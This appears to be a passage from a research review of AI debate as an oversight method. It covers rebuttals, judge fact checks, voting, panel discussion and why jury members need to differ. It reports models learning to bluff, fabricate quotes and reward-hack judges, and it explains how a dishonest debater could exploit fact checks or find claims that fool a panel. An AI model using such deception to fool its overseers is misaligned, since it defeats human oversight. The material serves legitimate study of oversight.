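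*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* found that a rebuttal helped when the judge was weakened, though preliminary runs with the normal judge showed no benefit. With the weakened judge, training went worst without a critic, better with one critique, and best when the solver could also answer the critique. The rebuttal made the solver nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and a single critique. The weakened judge's verdicts still matched the truth less closely than the normal judge's, but they got worse at about the same rate during training. The researchers suggest that this rate may matter more than how closely the verdicts match the truth at the start.

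These results are consistent if a rebuttal helps mainly when an opponent's speech is misleading and the judge can't tell without help. In the programming and logic debates, the critic chose its own side and wasn't trained to win. Its most common mistake was approving a wrong answer, which a reply can't fix because both speakers are then on the same side. When the critic made a sound objection, a careful judge could confirm it without hearing more. A rebuttal could therefore help mainly against false objections to correct answers, which were less common.

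In the weakened-judge runs, the critic had learned to bluff and the judge had little room to check its claims, so often only the solver's reply could keep a made-up quote from affecting the verdict. With the normal judge, the critic still raised weak objections, but the judge could work through them on its own.

More rounds may also help in hidden-text debates because each speech can introduce passages the judge can't otherwise see, as happened with the invoice in the Pashkov debate. This explanation is untested, since nobody has varied the number of rounds, the judge's access to the evidence and the debaters' training in one experiment.

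The two newer experiments also measured different things. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* measured the accuracy of single verdicts, and its researchers warn that rebuttals that don't change verdicts might still be useful in training. A rebuttal could, for example, discourage a critic from learning to bluff. In the weakened-judge runs, however, the critic kept bluffing when the solver could reply.

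### When a few fact checks make things worse

A verified quote proves only that the words are in the story. A small 2026 experiment let the judge check the debaters' claims as well. The experimenter used Claude Opus 4.6 to write page-long descriptions of three fictional worlds and 106 questions about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, which could read the descriptions, debated each question over three rounds, one arguing for the correct answer and the other for a wrong one. The judge, either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, could not read the descriptions.

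The judge could ask another copy of the 70B model, which had the description, for a limited number of fact checks. Each fact check had to ask whether the text supported a claim made in the debate, and the model could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The experimenter generated three debates on each question and had the judges rule on the same 318 transcripts with different numbers of fact checks. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

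| Fact checks allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% (39 debates) | not tested |

With two fact checks, the 70B judge went from about six wrong verdicts to about 30. The transcripts hadn't changed, so the checks caused nearly all of the increase. The 8B judge also did worse, though its smaller increases could be due to chance.

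The 39 debates with 20 checks contained no errors, but that sample is too small to show that 20 checks are better than none. If the true error rate were still 1.9%, a sample of that size would contain no errors almost half the time. Even at the 5.3% rate for five checks, this would happen about one time in eight. Twenty checks also exceeded the 8B judge's input limit.

The experimenter read the debates that a judge got right without checks and wrong with them, and found two kinds of failure. In one, which made up about 60% of these cases with the 70B judge, the judge checked a true claim by the honest debater and got an answer that made it look false. For example, a judge asked whether a government had paid a penalty of iron "without dispute". The description included the payment but didn't mention a dispute, so the answer should have been "not addressed", or "yes" if the judge had left out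 "without dispute". Instead, the judge got a "no" and took it as evidence that the honest debater was wrong.

The second failure accounted for about 80% of the cases with the 8B judge. The judge checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, got a "yes", and decided that this debater was more trustworthy. For example, one question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a country's economy. Both answers included the point that the blockade had forced the country to develop iron smelting, so confirming it didn't help the judge decide which debater was right.

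Most of what a competent liar says is true, so passing a fact check is weak evidence of honesty. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of an honest debater's claims would pass a check and 80% of a dishonest debater's would. If the judge starts at 50–50 and checks one claim, confidence in that debater should rise only to 53% if the claim passes, but fall to 33% if it fails. The 8B judge seems to have given far too much weight to a pass. The 70B judge was reasonable to take a failure seriously, but some of the failures were mistakes.

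A judge with only one or two checks would do better to test a claim that one debater makes and the other denies, since the answer can favor one over the other. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* similarly suggests that judges name the one check that would best decide the dispute, but doesn't test this. It also suggests improving the model that answers the questions.

The experiment probably understates how well a skilled liar could exploit fact checks. Without checks, the 70B judge was right 98% of the time about worlds it had never read about, which suggests that the dishonest debaters were weak. Debaters trained against a judge that trusts passed checks could learn to fill their speeches with true but irrelevant facts.

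### What voting adds

Several judges can vote on a verdict. If each is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of seven 71%. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy, to 35% with three judges and 29% with seven.

Carro and colleagues used individual verdicts from their debates about little-known technologies to work out how groups of judges would have voted. About half of the human judges started from a false general belief. A simple majority was right 43.1% of the time before reading the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When the researchers gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy was 45.8% before the debate and 65.3% afterwards, the highest of any method they tried with people. Both gains were statistically significant (p = 0.028).

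Most of that 19-point gain came from the debate. The individual verdicts in these groups were right 61.3% of the time after the debate. A simple majority vote added about one point to that, and weighted voting added about four. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 72 groups, which is too few to tell a four-point gain from chance. Before the debate, individual accuracy was about 47%, and voting lowered it slightly, as expected when judges are wrong more often than right.

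Confidence weighting works only if confident judges are more often right. Carro and colleagues found that they were. Accuracy rose from 61.3% for all verdicts to 74.0% for those with at least 75 out of 100 confidence. With a cutoff of 85, accuracy was 75.0%, but only 27.6% of the verdicts remained.

Choosing better judges may help more than using several. In Michael's human debates, the better half of the judges were each right at least 90% of the time, compared with 84% overall. Some may have been lucky, since each judged only a modest number of debates. A fair test would pick the best judges on one set of questions and measure their accuracy on another.

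### When judges discuss the verdict

In another of Carro's experiments, groups of two to four people read a debate and then discussed it for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. When people instead discussed the debate with two language models, each assigned to argue for one of the answers, their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could easily be chance.

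Panels of models did no better. In the main tests, every judge on a panel was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, prompted with either a true or a false belief about the general topic. One belief always had a majority of a single judge (two to one, or four to three). Half of the panels started with a majority for the false belief, so accuracy was almost certain to be near 50% unless the debate could change the judges' minds.

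| Three-judge panel | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 52.5% | 55.3% | – |
| Discussion, no agreement needed | 51.1% | no significant change | 50.0% |
| Discussion until agreement | – | 49.0% | 44.0% |

The gains from voting could be due to chance, but the drop in accuracy when judges had to agree was significant (p = 0.022). This drop came from the panels that started with a majority for the true belief, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Increasing the panels from three judges to seven brought no significant improvement.

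In three-judge panels that didn't have to agree, judges in the minority changed their answers during discussion 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When three-judge panels had to agree, 53.8% of minority judges gave way. Minority judges gave way more often when they were right than when they were wrong, even though those who were right were slightly more confident. The rates were 25.8% against 17.7% in three-judge panels and 16.5% against 8.6% in seven-judge panels. In the three-judge panels, the difference between right and wrong judges was not significant after the researchers accounted for confidence (p = 0.22).

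Carro and colleagues say this could challenge the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. It is weak evidence against that premise, because the judges weren't trying to win and the prompt had told half of them something false. The researchers also suggest an alternative explanation, that judges held on to the false belief more firmly.

By contrast, when the researchers drew seven judges from five models and gave them different personas, discussion raised the panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006). In these mixed panels, wrong minorities gave way more often than right ones (27.8% against 11.1%). The researchers changed the models and the personas together, so it's unclear which one helped. They also didn't test voting without discussion in mixed panels.

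### Why the judges have to differ

Voudouris and colleagues made the theoretical case for juries in 2026. As Carro and colleagues summarize it, a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and a diverse jury may reduce that risk. A debater can steer the debate towards certain claims, so the jury's accuracy on the worst of these matters, rather than its accuracy on an average one.

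Suppose a dishonest debater can steer the debate to any of 1,000 claims, and a judge would get 100 of them wrong. The debater then has 100 ways to win. With three judges who are each wrong about a different, random 100 claims, only about 28 claims would fool a majority. With seven such judges, about three claims would. Adding judges makes a winning claim much harder to find, but a debater who can search all 1,000 would still find one.

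If the judges are copies of the same model, they are all wrong about the same 100 claims, so a jury of any size is as easy to fool as one judge. The training runs in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* support this. The researchers averaged eight votes from the judge model on every solution, which reduces random mistakes but not consistent ones, and the solver trained without a critic still learned to fool the judge.

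Different models may also share mistakes, especially if their training text was similar. Carro's debaters argued for assigned statements, so they couldn't look for claims that would fool the whole panel. Nobody has yet trained debaters against a jury of different models to see how long its verdicts stay accurate.
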